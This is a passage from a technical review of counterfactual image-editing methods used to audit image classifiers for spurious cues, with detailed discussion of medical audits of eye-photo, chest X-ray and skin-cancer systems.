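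Such edits can be convincing even when the method uses no classifier. He and Gori derive their edits entirely from the differences between two sets of images. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zia, Nisar and Murtaza, 2023) uses CycleGAN to turn scans of tuberculosis and brain tumors into healthy ones. These images may be useful to doctors, but they can't explain a classifier that wasn't used to produce them.

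An auditor can separate the classifier's contribution from the data's by training another generator for a classifier known not to use the cue. Singla and colleagues' two smile classifiers allowed this kind of comparison. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) made it with chest X-rays in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They added a black dot to most of the pneumonia images and a few of the healthy ones. They reported that 90% of the pneumonia images had a dot, but their image counts give 78%.

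They trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with Group-DRO, a method that considers images with and without the dot separately so that the classifier can't do well by relying on it. They then trained a generator based on CycleGAN for each classifier. A separate detector, d, estimated whether an image contained the dot, and they measured how much each edit changed its output:

|d(x) − d(x̃)|.

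The average change was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the Group-DRO classifier. Both generators learned from the same images, so the difference of 0.68 is strong evidence that the edits for the ordinary classifier reflect its use of the dot. The remaining 0.12 could come from the generator, from detector errors, or from the Group-DRO classifier still using the dot to some extent.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference (0.76 against 0.22) with real medical devices that correlated with fluid around the lungs, although the detector was less reliable for devices. Standard measures would have missed the problem with the dot, because the edits for both classifiers were about equally similar to the originals and both sets strongly changed the classifier's output.

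Training the second classifier requires knowing which images contain the cue. Without a suspected cue, an auditor can at least check that the explanation depends on the classifier at all. *Gifsplanation* does this by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing each new explanation with the original. Its explanations changed faster than the heatmaps did, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. For StylEx, this check would require training another generator.

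### Testing against a known answer

Planting a shortcut gives the auditor a known answer, as with the hair color and bangs in the DISSECT experiments. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari planted one by adding two classifiers' outputs together:

f_biased(x) = f_smiling(x) + 0.3 · f_arched eyebrows(x).

They then edited a face to lower the biased classifier's score and divided the change in the eyebrow classifier's output by the change in the biased classifier's. The ratio was 0.97, compared with 0.01 when they edited the same face for the original smile classifier. The test detected the planted cue, and the change was also visible in the picture.

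However, their attribute classifiers share every layer except the last. A hidden pattern that disturbs the shared layers could change several scores at once, so the scores are not independent evidence. An auditor should use attribute classifiers trained separately, preferably on data in which the attributes aren't correlated.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, the work that introduced DiME, object to tests in which two attributes always occur together. In real collections of faces, many attributes correlate to different degrees, and the networks that score the edits can learn those correlations too. They propose a measure called correlation difference:

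CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|.

Here c_qa is the correlation between attributes q and a in the labels, and c′_qa is the correlation between their changes when the edits target q. Lower values are better. DiME scored 2.30 and an older method scored 2.36.

This makes the test more realistic but treats the correlations in the data as the correct answer. If a big-nose classifier ignores gender, a faithful edit should leave gender unchanged, but the measure would penalize that edit. Correlation difference therefore can't distinguish a classifier's bias from a bias in the generator's training data.

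### Can people find a planted bias?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactual images help people find planted biases. They used a program to draw two kinds of abstract animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made their color and block shape correlate with the kind. The program let them change one property at a time and measure its true effect on the classifier.

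One group of participants saw counterfactual images, and another saw a grid of 50 unedited pictures sorted into five columns by the classifier's logit. Participants then judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes that a linear effect of the property explains.

| Property | True effect (R²) | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid |
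|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 0.93 | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Color of the animal | 0.75 | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | 0.31 | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background color | 0.01 | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 0.00 | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

After exclusions, 62 people had seen counterfactuals and 71 had seen the grid. The two groups did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactuals helped people find the color bias but led more of them to believe that the background mattered. A third group, who saw automatically discovered concepts as highlighted regions, got 32% right, which is worse than guessing.

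The background did change slightly in the counterfactuals. A separate network, trained on unbiased pictures, measured an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.662 in the legs and 0.440 in the animal's color. Of the 21 participants who reported seeing the background change, 12 concluded that it was relevant.

These counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can turn the classifier's own features back into an image. The edits still contained a misleading side effect, even though there was no separate generator to introduce it. The study probably also made the task easier than a real audit, because its questions named every property to consider. In a real audit, a cue such as surgical ink would not be listed in advance.

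Counterfactuals did not help radiologists spot a classifier's mistakes either. In the *Gifsplanation* study, two radiologists reviewed 240 chest X-ray predictions, half of them false positives, once with heatmaps and once with animated edits. With the edits, their confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in false positives should have fallen but rose by 0.04, which was not significant. One radiologist suspected that the classifier was using chest tubes to predict a collapsed lung. This shortcut is plausible because doctors treat the condition with these tubes.

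### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that generative methods use one black box to explain another. An edited image depends on the classifier's boundary, the generator's image prior (what it has learned about how images look) and quirks of the optimization, and it is hard to tell which of these caused a given change. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises the related concern that an external encoder may introduce its own bias if it doesn't match the classifier.

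Kelly and colleagues use no generator. For each image classified as diseased, a program called ReX covers different parts and checks whether the classifier's decision changes. It uses the results to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the diagnosis. A stricter version, called the complete explanation, also requires that the diagnosis change when those pixels are removed.

To explain a "healthy" decision, the method finds the most similar diseased image and looks up its explanation. It places a small rectangle at the corresponding location on the healthy image and changes the pixel values inside it, step by step, toward values from the explanation. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, the method tries a larger rectangle. The method has no random steps, and a doctor can choose where to place the rectangle.

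They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labeled negative. With complete explanations, it flipped the decision for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and for 67% of the skin lesions within 0.48. The GAN and diffusion methods they compared it with changed the images much more, though on skin lesions those methods flipped more decisions when allowed larger changes. The GAN's edits also resembled one another far more than the original images did, which suggests that it had learned one general transformation.

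These results show that the method makes small edits, but not that people learn the right cue from them. Kelly and colleagues did not plant a shortcut, score the edits with a second classifier or test them on users. They also did not compare their method with StylEx or progressive exaggeration.

The method transfers a sorted list of pixel values without their arrangement, so it can make a patch brighter or redder but can't reproduce a ragged border. If the classifier relies on the border, the patch might still flip the decision, and the viewer would see only a change in color. Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit should expose such behavior, since a classifier that reports a tumor because of a meaningless patch is flawed. That is a good reason to use the method to test robustness, but the flaw may have little to do with the classifier's decisions on ordinary images.

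Zia and colleagues suspect that unrealistic edits give unreliable explanations because unusual inputs easily fool classifiers. An experiment by Bender and colleagues supports this suspicion. On simple pictures of squares, 96.1% of SCE's flips carried over to the second classifier, but only 41.4% did without the diffusion model that keeps the edits realistic. Removing the diffusion model also reduced the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removed, from 93.4% to 32.8%.

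Realism is not sufficient, however. DiME also uses a diffusion model, yet most of its flips failed the same test when the photographs contained a copyright tag. The objection by Kelly and colleagues can also be answered without removing the generator. Kumar and colleagues kept the image prior and changed the classifier, which let them measure how much of the edit depended on the classifier.

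## What have these methods found in medical image classifiers?

Researchers have used these methods in two large audits of medical classifiers. Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight tasks involving eye photographs and chest X-rays (*eBioMedicine*, 2024). *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied a modified version of progressive exaggeration to five systems that look for skin cancer, including two smartphone apps. Both audits found signs that doctors already use as well as cues that look like shortcuts. Only DeGrave and colleagues then changed one of the suspected cues in real photographs to see whether the classifiers would respond.

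### Eight tasks and an expert panel

The photographs of the outer eye came from a screening program for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles County, so every patient had diabetes. The retinal photographs came from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers, about 92% of them White. Lang and colleagues trained one chest X-ray classifier to detect abnormalities, using Indian and American images, and another to predict race, using images from a Boston hospital's critical care units.

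The table gives each classifier's AUC, the number of attributes that passed the 0.15 selection rule and the number that the panel discussed.

| Task | Images | AUC | Attributes that passed | Attributes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Outer eye | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| High blood sugar | Outer eye | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Low hemoglobin | Outer eye | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
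| Smoking | Retina | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Sex | Retina | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Any abnormality | Chest X-ray | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Black race | Chest X-ray | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues planned to explain only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, because a weaker classifier may not have learned much about the condition. Four of the eight classifiers fall below that level, two of them by about 0.1. An attribute that affects the blood-sugar classifier is still one of its cues, but it is poor evidence of how diabetes changes the eye.

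The panel had seven members for X-rays, including a radiologist, and eight for eye photographs, including two ophthalmologists. The other members were two machine-learning engineers and specialists in fields such as epidemiology and human–computer interaction. For each attribute, the panel watched five animated images that also showed the prediction changing. The doctors first described what changed, and then the social scientists added their notes. All the members reviewed the notes separately before meeting to discuss them.

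The panel could see the classifier's prediction, so its descriptions were not independent of it. A radiologist who watches the abnormality score rise may look for a disease that would justify it. The panel also ran out of time to discuss 27 of the 42 attributes.

### Signs that doctors already knew

Seven of the 15 attributes the panel discussed matched known medical signs. Two of these came from the cataract classifier, which responded to pale spokes extending toward the center of the lens and to a dimmer red reflection from the retina. Doctors can see both signs, so cataract was a good check on the method. The abnormality classifier responded to an enlarged left side of the heart and to a wider central chest, which can result from an enlarged aorta.

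The other three signs came from classifiers for conditions that doctors don't normally diagnose from these photographs. Narrower arteries in the retina raised the prediction of high blood pressure, and wider veins raised the prediction of smoking. Fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the prediction of low hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Earlier research had linked each sign to its condition, so StylEx found cues that nobody had used to define the labels.

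Identifying a cue can leave much unexplained, as with the smoking result. Wide veins are also associated with cardiovascular disease, so the classifier may be detecting either an effect of smoking or a disease that many smokers happen to have. The panel doubted that anyone could find enough smokers without cardiovascular disease to separate the two explanations.

### Eyeliner, dark X-rays and missing patients

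Five attributes seemed to be artifacts of the data. The best known is eyeliner, which raised the predictions of both low hemoglobin and female sex. The machine-learning researchers first described it only as "eye makeup." The medical expert suggested it was a proxy for sex, since women wear more eye makeup and tend to have lower hemoglobin.

For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 12% of the women and 4% of the men have low hemoglobin. Half of the women and none of the men wear eyeliner, and among women, eyeliner is unrelated to hemoglobin. Low hemoglobin would then affect 12% of the people with eyeliner and 6.7% of everyone else. A classifier could therefore use eyeliner to improve its predictions across the whole dataset, though not among women alone.

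The panel's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Lang and colleagues point out that low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, but the median age in this dataset was 57.8, so most of the women were probably past reproductive age. They did not report whether hemoglobin levels differed between women with and without eyeliner. The extra prediction of sex also adds only weak support, because both predictions come from the same network.

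Exposure affected the abnormality classifier, but Lang and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction. Their abstract and discussion link abnormality to underexposed X-rays, while their results link it to overexposed, darker ones. The link to overexposure is probably correct, because their detailed description of the attribute also mentions darker images, and more exposure darkens an X-ray.

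The panel suspected that portable X-ray machines explained the link. Hospital staff use them at the bedside for patients too sick to stand, and the exposure of the resulting images varies more. If so, exposure would be a shortcut, since it would reflect where the patient was and not what was wrong with the lungs. Lang and colleagues suggested training separate classifiers for bedside and standing X-rays but did not do so.

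A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the blood-sugar classifier's predicted chance of high blood sugar. The doctors expected the opposite, because a thicker ring is common in older people and average blood sugar tends to rise with age. Researchers who knew the dataset suggested this was because the screening program refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy.

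Lang and colleagues then plotted blood sugar and diabetic eye disease against age in the dataset, and the plots supported this explanation. This is one of the few hypotheses they checked against data. The ring could still help a classifier within this program, but the relationship might reverse in a clinic that keeps its sickest patients.

### How the panel handled race

Doctors aren't trained to identify race from chest X-rays, but earlier research had shown that a network can do it. The Boston patients had reported their own race at admission. StylEx showed that more visible bones made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones made it less likely.

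Bones that stand out more on an X-ray may be denser, and previous studies had reported average differences in bone density between racial groups. The panel declined to conclude that biology explained the cue. It treated race as a social category and listed nutrition, environmental exposure and unmeasured features of the dataset as possible causes. It also asked whether the result would hold within age groups.

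That caution was justified, because the images show only that the classifier responds when the bones stand out more. Lang and colleagues had no measurements of bone density, nutrition or environmental exposure, so they could not tell which explanation was right or rule out a biological contribution.

The panel treated the other two cues as likely confounders, properties that are correlated with race because of some third factor. It knew of no racial differences in lung volume. Large upper lungs can be a sign of chronic lung disease, but unequal screening makes it hard to know how common that disease is in each group.

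The panel related the collarbones to how the X-rays were taken, since collarbones tend to appear higher on bedside X-rays. Because Black patients are hospitalized more often, the panel expected more of their X-rays to be taken at the bedside, which would make high collarbones a sign of Black race. The classifier used them in the opposite way, possibly because 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients were bedside images, compared with 75.9% for White patients.

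The difference is in the right direction but small. The published counts imply that someone who guessed race only from the type of X-ray would get an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.96 for the classifier. The collarbones may well reflect the type of X-ray, but most of the classifier's accuracy must come from something else. Lang and colleagues also consider curvature of the spine, but that doesn't fit the direction of the effect. They call for further investigation.

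### Two hypotheses about the eye

Two attributes might reflect something new to medicine. One was the visibility of blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. More visible vessels in a retinal photograph raised the classifier's estimated probability that the patient was male, although previous research had suggested the opposite. The panel proposed that nearsightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in the dataset, since both can affect how clearly the choroid shows.

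The second attribute was a paler eyelid margin, which raised the prediction of high blood sugar. The panel suggested that changes in the eyelid's oil glands might explain this, because people with diabetes have more disease in these glands. It also listed makeup, hygiene and medication as possible explanations. The classifier's AUC was only 0.70, and Lang and colleagues write that the sign should not be used alone for screening.

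The audit has not confirmed either hypothesis. Researchers could test the one about the sex classifier by comparing men and women with similar pigmentation and nearsightedness, and a doctor could test the one about the eyelid by examining the glands of patients whose photographs show pale margins. Lang and colleagues present both as ideas for later studies and say their method was not designed to establish causes.

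### Five systems that look for skin cancer

StylEx works best on standardized pictures such as retinal photographs, and Lang and colleagues warn that it can struggle with the varied backgrounds and lighting of dermatology. DeGrave and colleagues took on such images with progressive exaggeration. They audited these systems:

| System | Origin | Images it was meant for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Ordinary and magnified |
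| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version was approved in Europe | Ordinary |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Ordinary |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Ordinary |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of a competition winner | Magnified |

The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based computer vision model for dermatology, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, but consumers could download both apps. The apps run their networks on the phone, so DeGrave and colleagues could unpack the Android files and rebuild the classifiers in software that computes gradients. The rebuilt Scanoma classifier's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's. An auditor can sometimes get gradients from a commercial product without the vendor's help, though the developers of several other systems declined to share theirs.

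The researchers used 20,260 magnified images from the ISIC collection and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, all showing melanomas or harmless growths that resemble them. They trained ten generators, one for each system on each collection. They also tested the systems on 282 photographs from a third collection, which included rarer diseases and a wider range of skin tones. None of the systems had trained on this collection, and all of them performed unsatisfactorily on it.

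### A discriminator that ignores the target

In the original version of progressive exaggeration, the discriminator receives the requested probability bin and can push the generator to add features that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues removed this input but kept the rest of the discriminator loss. The discriminator still pushes the generator toward realistic images, but no longer toward images that resemble melanoma photographs in particular. Only the classifier loss measures how well the generator has met the requested probability.

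They tested the change with a planted red dot. They first trained a classifier on images without dots, so it could not have learned to link dots to a diagnosis. They then added a dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. With the original discriminator, the generator changed the dot when it changed the diagnosis, but with the new one it left the dot unchanged.

This result is useful because the dot and melanoma always occurred together in the generator's data, which should have made the mistake easy. But DeGrave and colleagues show only example images and give no error rate. They also did not run the opposite test, with a classifier that *did* use the dot. Without that test, a generator that never changed dots would have passed. Kumar and colleagues covered both cases by comparing two pneumonia classifiers.

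The edited images made by DeGrave and colleagues can differ in attributes that aren't important to the classifier, although they write that every differing attribute is important. This can happen even without bins, because the discriminator can push the generator to change cues together if they usually occur together in the photographs.

Lowering the weight of the reconstruction losses from 100 to 3 also made the edits easier to see. A new generator design preserved fine details such as hair, which turned out to affect some of the classifiers.

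### What two dermatologists saw

For each photograph, the generator made one version meant to be classified as benign and one meant to be classified as malignant. The researchers rejected pairs that the classifier did not label as intended. Two dermatologists then screened the pictures for visible artifacts, and either could reject an image. To compare all five systems on the same lesions, the researchers kept a photograph only if its edits passed for every system. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 magnified images.

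This screening makes the comparison fair but narrows it to the 92 photographs that all five generators could edit cleanly, about a tenth of the Fitzpatrick17k images. The audit could therefore miss a cue that appears mostly in cluttered or unusual photographs.

Each dermatologist examined all 960 pairs without knowing which system had produced each pair or which picture was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they chose the picture more likely to show a melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed and which picture showed more of it. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

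DeGrave and colleagues scored each attribute by how often the dermatologists noted it. They called an attribute predominantly benign or malignant if it appeared more than twice as often in that direction as in the other. For example, if the dermatologists noted pinker skin 60 times in the benign picture and 20 times in the malignant one across 200 assessments of one system, it would count as predominantly benign. If the counts were 60 and 40, its direction would count as mixed.

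The score measures how often people saw a change, not how strongly the classifier responded to it. A faint change in texture could have a large effect on the classifier and still go unnoticed. The score also depends on the generator, since some changes may be easier for it to draw than others.

### Dark moles, pink skin and hair

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for all five systems, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It nearly always appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. When the number of colors in the lesion differed, the malignant version usually had more. In magnified images, DeepDerm and the two apps responded to irregular pigment networks, another recognized sign of melanoma.

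ModelDerm was the exception. On magnified images, which it had never trained on, darker lesions made it less likely to predict melanoma. For one melanoma it missed, the edits suggested that it would have answered correctly with a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair.

The surrounding skin also changed. More hair was usually associated with benign predictions in magnified images but could be associated with malignant ones in ordinary photographs. The effect of brown spots varied between systems. More textured skin was associated with benign predictions from Scanoma and ModelDerm, and Scanoma appears to have mistaken one harmless lesion for melanoma partly because the skin around it was smooth.

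Some of these background cues may be medically relevant. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is. Pinker skin is harder to justify as a cue because the tint often covered the whole picture, as it would after a change in lighting or a camera's color settings.

In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference overall and was consistently associated with malignant predictions. The effect was strongest for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator could not separate skin tone from shadows or camera exposure, so the audit does not show that the classifiers treat dark skin as a sign of cancer. Patients with dark skin could be harmed even if the classifiers respond only to shadows or exposure, because camera manufacturers have often designed color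 settings around light skin.

Surgical ink is not among the ten most frequent attributes for any of the systems, but they may still use it. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit provides little evidence about features that rarely appear in the images.

### How well did people and classifiers agree?

To compare the dermatologists' choices with the classifiers' labels, the researchers used Cohen's κ:

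κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which they agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance. With two pictures in random order, p_e is about 0.5, so agreement on 80% of pairs gives a κ of about 0.6, and agreement on 40% gives about −0.2. DeGrave and colleagues plot the κ values but don't state them. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both types of image. ModelDerm had a negative κ on magnified images, which means the dermatologists usually chose the picture it classified as benign.

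Agreement with the dermatologists was not a good guide to accuracy. SIIM-ISIC agreed with them less than Scanoma did, but it detected melanoma better in ordinary photographs, even though it had not been trained on any. A classifier can use cues that look sensible to a doctor and still combine them poorly.

The two dermatologists sometimes noticed different things. DeGrave's (2024) dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that these differences usually did not lead to conflicting conclusions about whether an attribute mattered or in which direction. But there were only two readers, both with six years of experience as dermatologists. The naming was less consistent. The preprint describes the skin texture as "skin grooves," while the dissertation uses the broader term "reticulation," a netlike pattern.

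The audit was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The dissertation is more cautious than the preprint in several places. It often describes what changed in the edited images, where the preprint said that a system based its decision on the attribute. The dissertation's wording is more accurate when the evidence comes from edited images alone.

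### Changing the color of real photographs

DeGrave and colleagues tested the pink tint directly. They used ordinary color conversion, without a generator, to shift the color of all 20,260 magnified images while leaving the shapes unchanged. They then ran the original and shifted versions through each classifier.

The results matched the dermatologists' observations. A pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's melanoma predictions and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change from any color shift was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, enough to move a prediction from 0.60 to 0.43 and change the diagnosis. This is strong evidence that color balance affects the classifiers and that the cue was not an artifact of the generators.

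The dermatologists noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm responded most strongly to a color shift. An auditor can decide what to test first by how often dermatologists notice a change, but has to run the test to learn how much the change affects the classifier.

The test covered only one attribute. Software can tint a photograph evenly, but DeGrave and colleagues knew of no reliable way to add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The tint changed both the lesion and the skin around it, so the result supports an effect of overall color but does not isolate the effect of the background.

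They also retrained the Scanoma generator on the same data. In the examples they show, three separately trained versions made the same main changes, such as darkening the lesion or reddening the skin. They did not repeat the full annotation, but this agreement makes it less likely that the findings came from chance in a single training run.

### From a named cue to a tested one

In both audits, the generator produced a change and people named it. The name can be wrong or incomplete, particularly when one edit changes several features, as in the chest X-ray version of StylEx by Atad and colleagues. DISCOVER's edited embryo images carry the same risk. Researchers still have to test whether the classifier responds to the named property and separately investigate why that property is associated with the label.

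Lang and colleagues mostly investigated how cues became associated with labels in the data. Their count of bedside X-rays could explain why collarbone position correlates with race in the Boston data, but it doesn't show that moving the collarbones alone would change the classifier's output. The color test by DeGrave and colleagues shows that the skin-cancer systems respond to tint, but not how tint became associated with melanoma in their training data.

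Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. An auditor could darken real chest X-rays in software and measure the abnormality classifier's response, which would also show whether underexposure or overexposure raises its score. For the low-hemoglobin classifier, an auditor could photograph volunteers with and without eyeliner on the same day, to change the makeup while their hemoglobin stayed the same. Comparing hemoglobin among women of similar ages who do and don't wear eyeliner would then test the panel's explanation.

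Removing a confirmed cue may not fix the classifier. DeGrave also reports on classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and had learned to use differences between hospitals. Cropping the images did not significantly improve their performance at a new hospital (p = 0.46 and 0.60 on two datasets). With only five trained models in each comparison, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Cropping would also have left any differences within the remaining image for the classifiers to use.

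## Is it still worth training a generator for each classifier?

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators to audit five skin-cancer systems, and a new version of any system would need new generators. Training a StylEx generator takes about a week on eight graphics processors. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) names this computation as one of StylEx's two main drawbacks; the other is that people must label the attributes by hand. The alternative is to train one diffusion model on the images, leave it fixed and use it for every classifier.

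A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program mixes an image x with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

As the step number t rises, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image fades into noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in z_t. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. One can edit a photograph by adding just enough noise to hide the details, then guiding the network as it fills them back in. Training is usually more stable than for a GAN because the generator isn't trained against a discriminator.

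### Steering a fixed model with the classifier's gradient

Jeanneret and colleagues used this process in DiME, an early method of this kind. The classifier had learned from clean photographs, so its output on a noisy image would be unreliable. At every step, DiME therefore finishes removing the noise, runs the classifier on the clean result and computes the gradient of

L = λ_c · L_class + λ_p · L_perc.

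The first term is high when the classifier doesn't give the target answer, and the second is high when the image looks different from the original. DiME uses the gradient to shift the next noisy image, then repeats this with slightly less noise.

DiME starts 60 steps away from a clean image. It needs about 60 passes through the network to produce the first clean image, 59 for the next, and so on, which adds up to about 1,830 passes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a similar figure of around 1,800 steps per edit. If the decision doesn't flip, DiME repeats the process with a larger λ_c, for up to three attempts, so a difficult face can take about 5,500 passes.

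Later methods are much faster. FastDiME estimates each clean image in a single pass. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level, uses a network that predicts the clean image directly, and stops once the target probability is high enough. It edited 1,000 small face images in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each, which is roughly three times as fast as the strongest recent alternative.

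FiRe also limits the visible edit to the largest connected patch that strongly affects the classifier. This keeps the edits small, but the method could not show a tint across the whole photograph, and it might leave out surgical ink away from the mole.

DiME's edits were more realistic than those of progressive exaggeration. On celebrity faces, DiME's FID (lower is better) was 3.2 for "smile" and 4.2 for "young", compared with 35.8 and 53.4 for progressive exaggeration. DiME's scores also stayed below 6 on the stricter sFID. A face-recognition network matched 95.3% of DiME's "young" edits to the original person, compared with 72.2% for progressive exaggeration. Jeanneret and colleagues took the older method's figures from an earlier paper rather than rerunning it. DiME's poor results with the copyright tag show that realistic edits can still mislead.

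### A reader test on retinal photographs

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) steered a fixed diffusion model to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. They trained the model without a classifier on about 49,600 photographs. To make sure it learned to draw lesions, they added two collections rich in diseased eyes and repeated the diseased images to balance them against the healthy ones.

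Following the classifier's own gradient often added hardly any visible disease. The researchers therefore trained a second, adversarially robust classifier, which learns to keep its answer when the pixels change slightly. Its gradients produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the original classifier. They combined the two by adjusting the robust classifier's gradient until it lay within a fixed angle of the original's. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) had developed this technique for classifiers of everyday photographs. It makes the edits easier to see, but some of what they show may come from the robust classifier rather than the one under audit.

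Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then looked at sets of three photographs and tried to pick the edited one. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With an older method that edits pixels without a generator, the ophthalmologists found 90.4% of the edits and the AI researchers 80.6%.

In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs for retinopathy. They graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones correctly, which was not a significant difference. More than five readers had already mistaken each edited photograph for real, so this result applies to the most convincing edits. Readers identified edited cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

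Neither test asked the readers to identify the cues the classifier used. Ilanchezian and colleagues wanted images for explaining classifiers, but also for teaching and patient education, where realism matters more. They did not compare their method with StylEx because they considered its published code and model details insufficient to reproduce the results.

Each edit took 1.14 minutes on one graphics processor, or 19 hours for 1,000 images. A week on eight processors is 1,344 processor-hours, enough for about 70,000 edits at that speed. The hardware differs and the diffusion model also has to be trained once, but few audits would need that many edits.

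### One edit per image, or a direction for all of them

Gradient steering's larger disadvantage is that it produces a separate edit for each photograph. If 30 of 1,000 edits add ink, an auditor has to notice the pattern. With a StylEx coordinate, the auditor can make the same change to all 1,000 photographs and measure its average effect.

Some methods offer several edits of the same photograph. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) prevents each new edit from changing the regions that earlier ones changed. If the first edit darkens the mole, the second has to change a different region and might add ink beside the mole. This separates cues by location, so it would not separate a mole's color from its texture. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) instead lets the user select the concepts and regions that guide an edit.

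Jain and colleagues use a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image with a content code, usually 512 numbers, and a separate noise code. Directions in the content code are reusable because moving the code in one direction can make a similar change to many images, while the noise code keeps the fine detail.

### DiffEx, the closest relative of StylEx

*DiffEx* builds the classifier into a diffusion autoencoder in much the same way as StylEx builds it into a GAN. It appends the classifier's output to the content code and trains the model to minimize

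L = L_diffusion + λ · KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)],

where the first term measures errors in estimating the noise and the second is StylEx's classifier loss.

DiffEx then uses contrastive learning to find a small set of directions. A network computes each direction from the image's code, so "direction 5" can differ slightly from image to image.

DiffEx's selection rule resembles AttFind's, and both remove images that have already been explained. But DiffEx measures changes in probability instead of logits, so it favors borderline images, as does the 0.15 rule in the medical study.

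For a gender classifier, the top direction out of ten shortened women's hair, and another added makeup to men. In microscope images of breast cancer cells, the three strongest directions reproduced different effects of a toxic drug, such as the loss of cytoplasm and of whole cells. In images of the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, every direction showed the same change, so the contrastive loss did not guarantee distinct cues.

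*DiffEx* reports no flip rate, so its sufficiency can't be compared with StylEx's. It does report that the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate on rebuilt images. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the content code, which is the editable one, contains the cues, because the noise code also helps rebuild the image. If a small ink mark is stored in the noise code, the rebuilt photograph will include it, but no direction in the content code will add or remove it.

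### Directions from a single photograph

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, search the content codes of a diffusion autoencoder trained without the classifier. They take one photograph, make thousands of slightly altered versions of its content code, and generate an image from each. For each image, they record the classifier's score and the visual distance from the original. They then train a small proxy network to predict both numbers from the code.

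The proxy's gradient gives the main direction, which changes the score fastest for a given visual change. The proxy's second derivatives give further directions at right angles to one another, and the method ranks these by the curvature of the combined score and distance along each. For every new photograph, the method tries 128 step lengths and keeps the best.

Moving along a single main direction flipped 96.0% to 97.5% of decisions about age and smiling on two face datasets. On chest X-rays, the rate was 91.1% for fluid around the lungs, 78.3% for a partly collapsed lung and 74.7% for lung lesions. These rates are high partly because each image gets its own step length, so they are not directly comparable with StylEx's.

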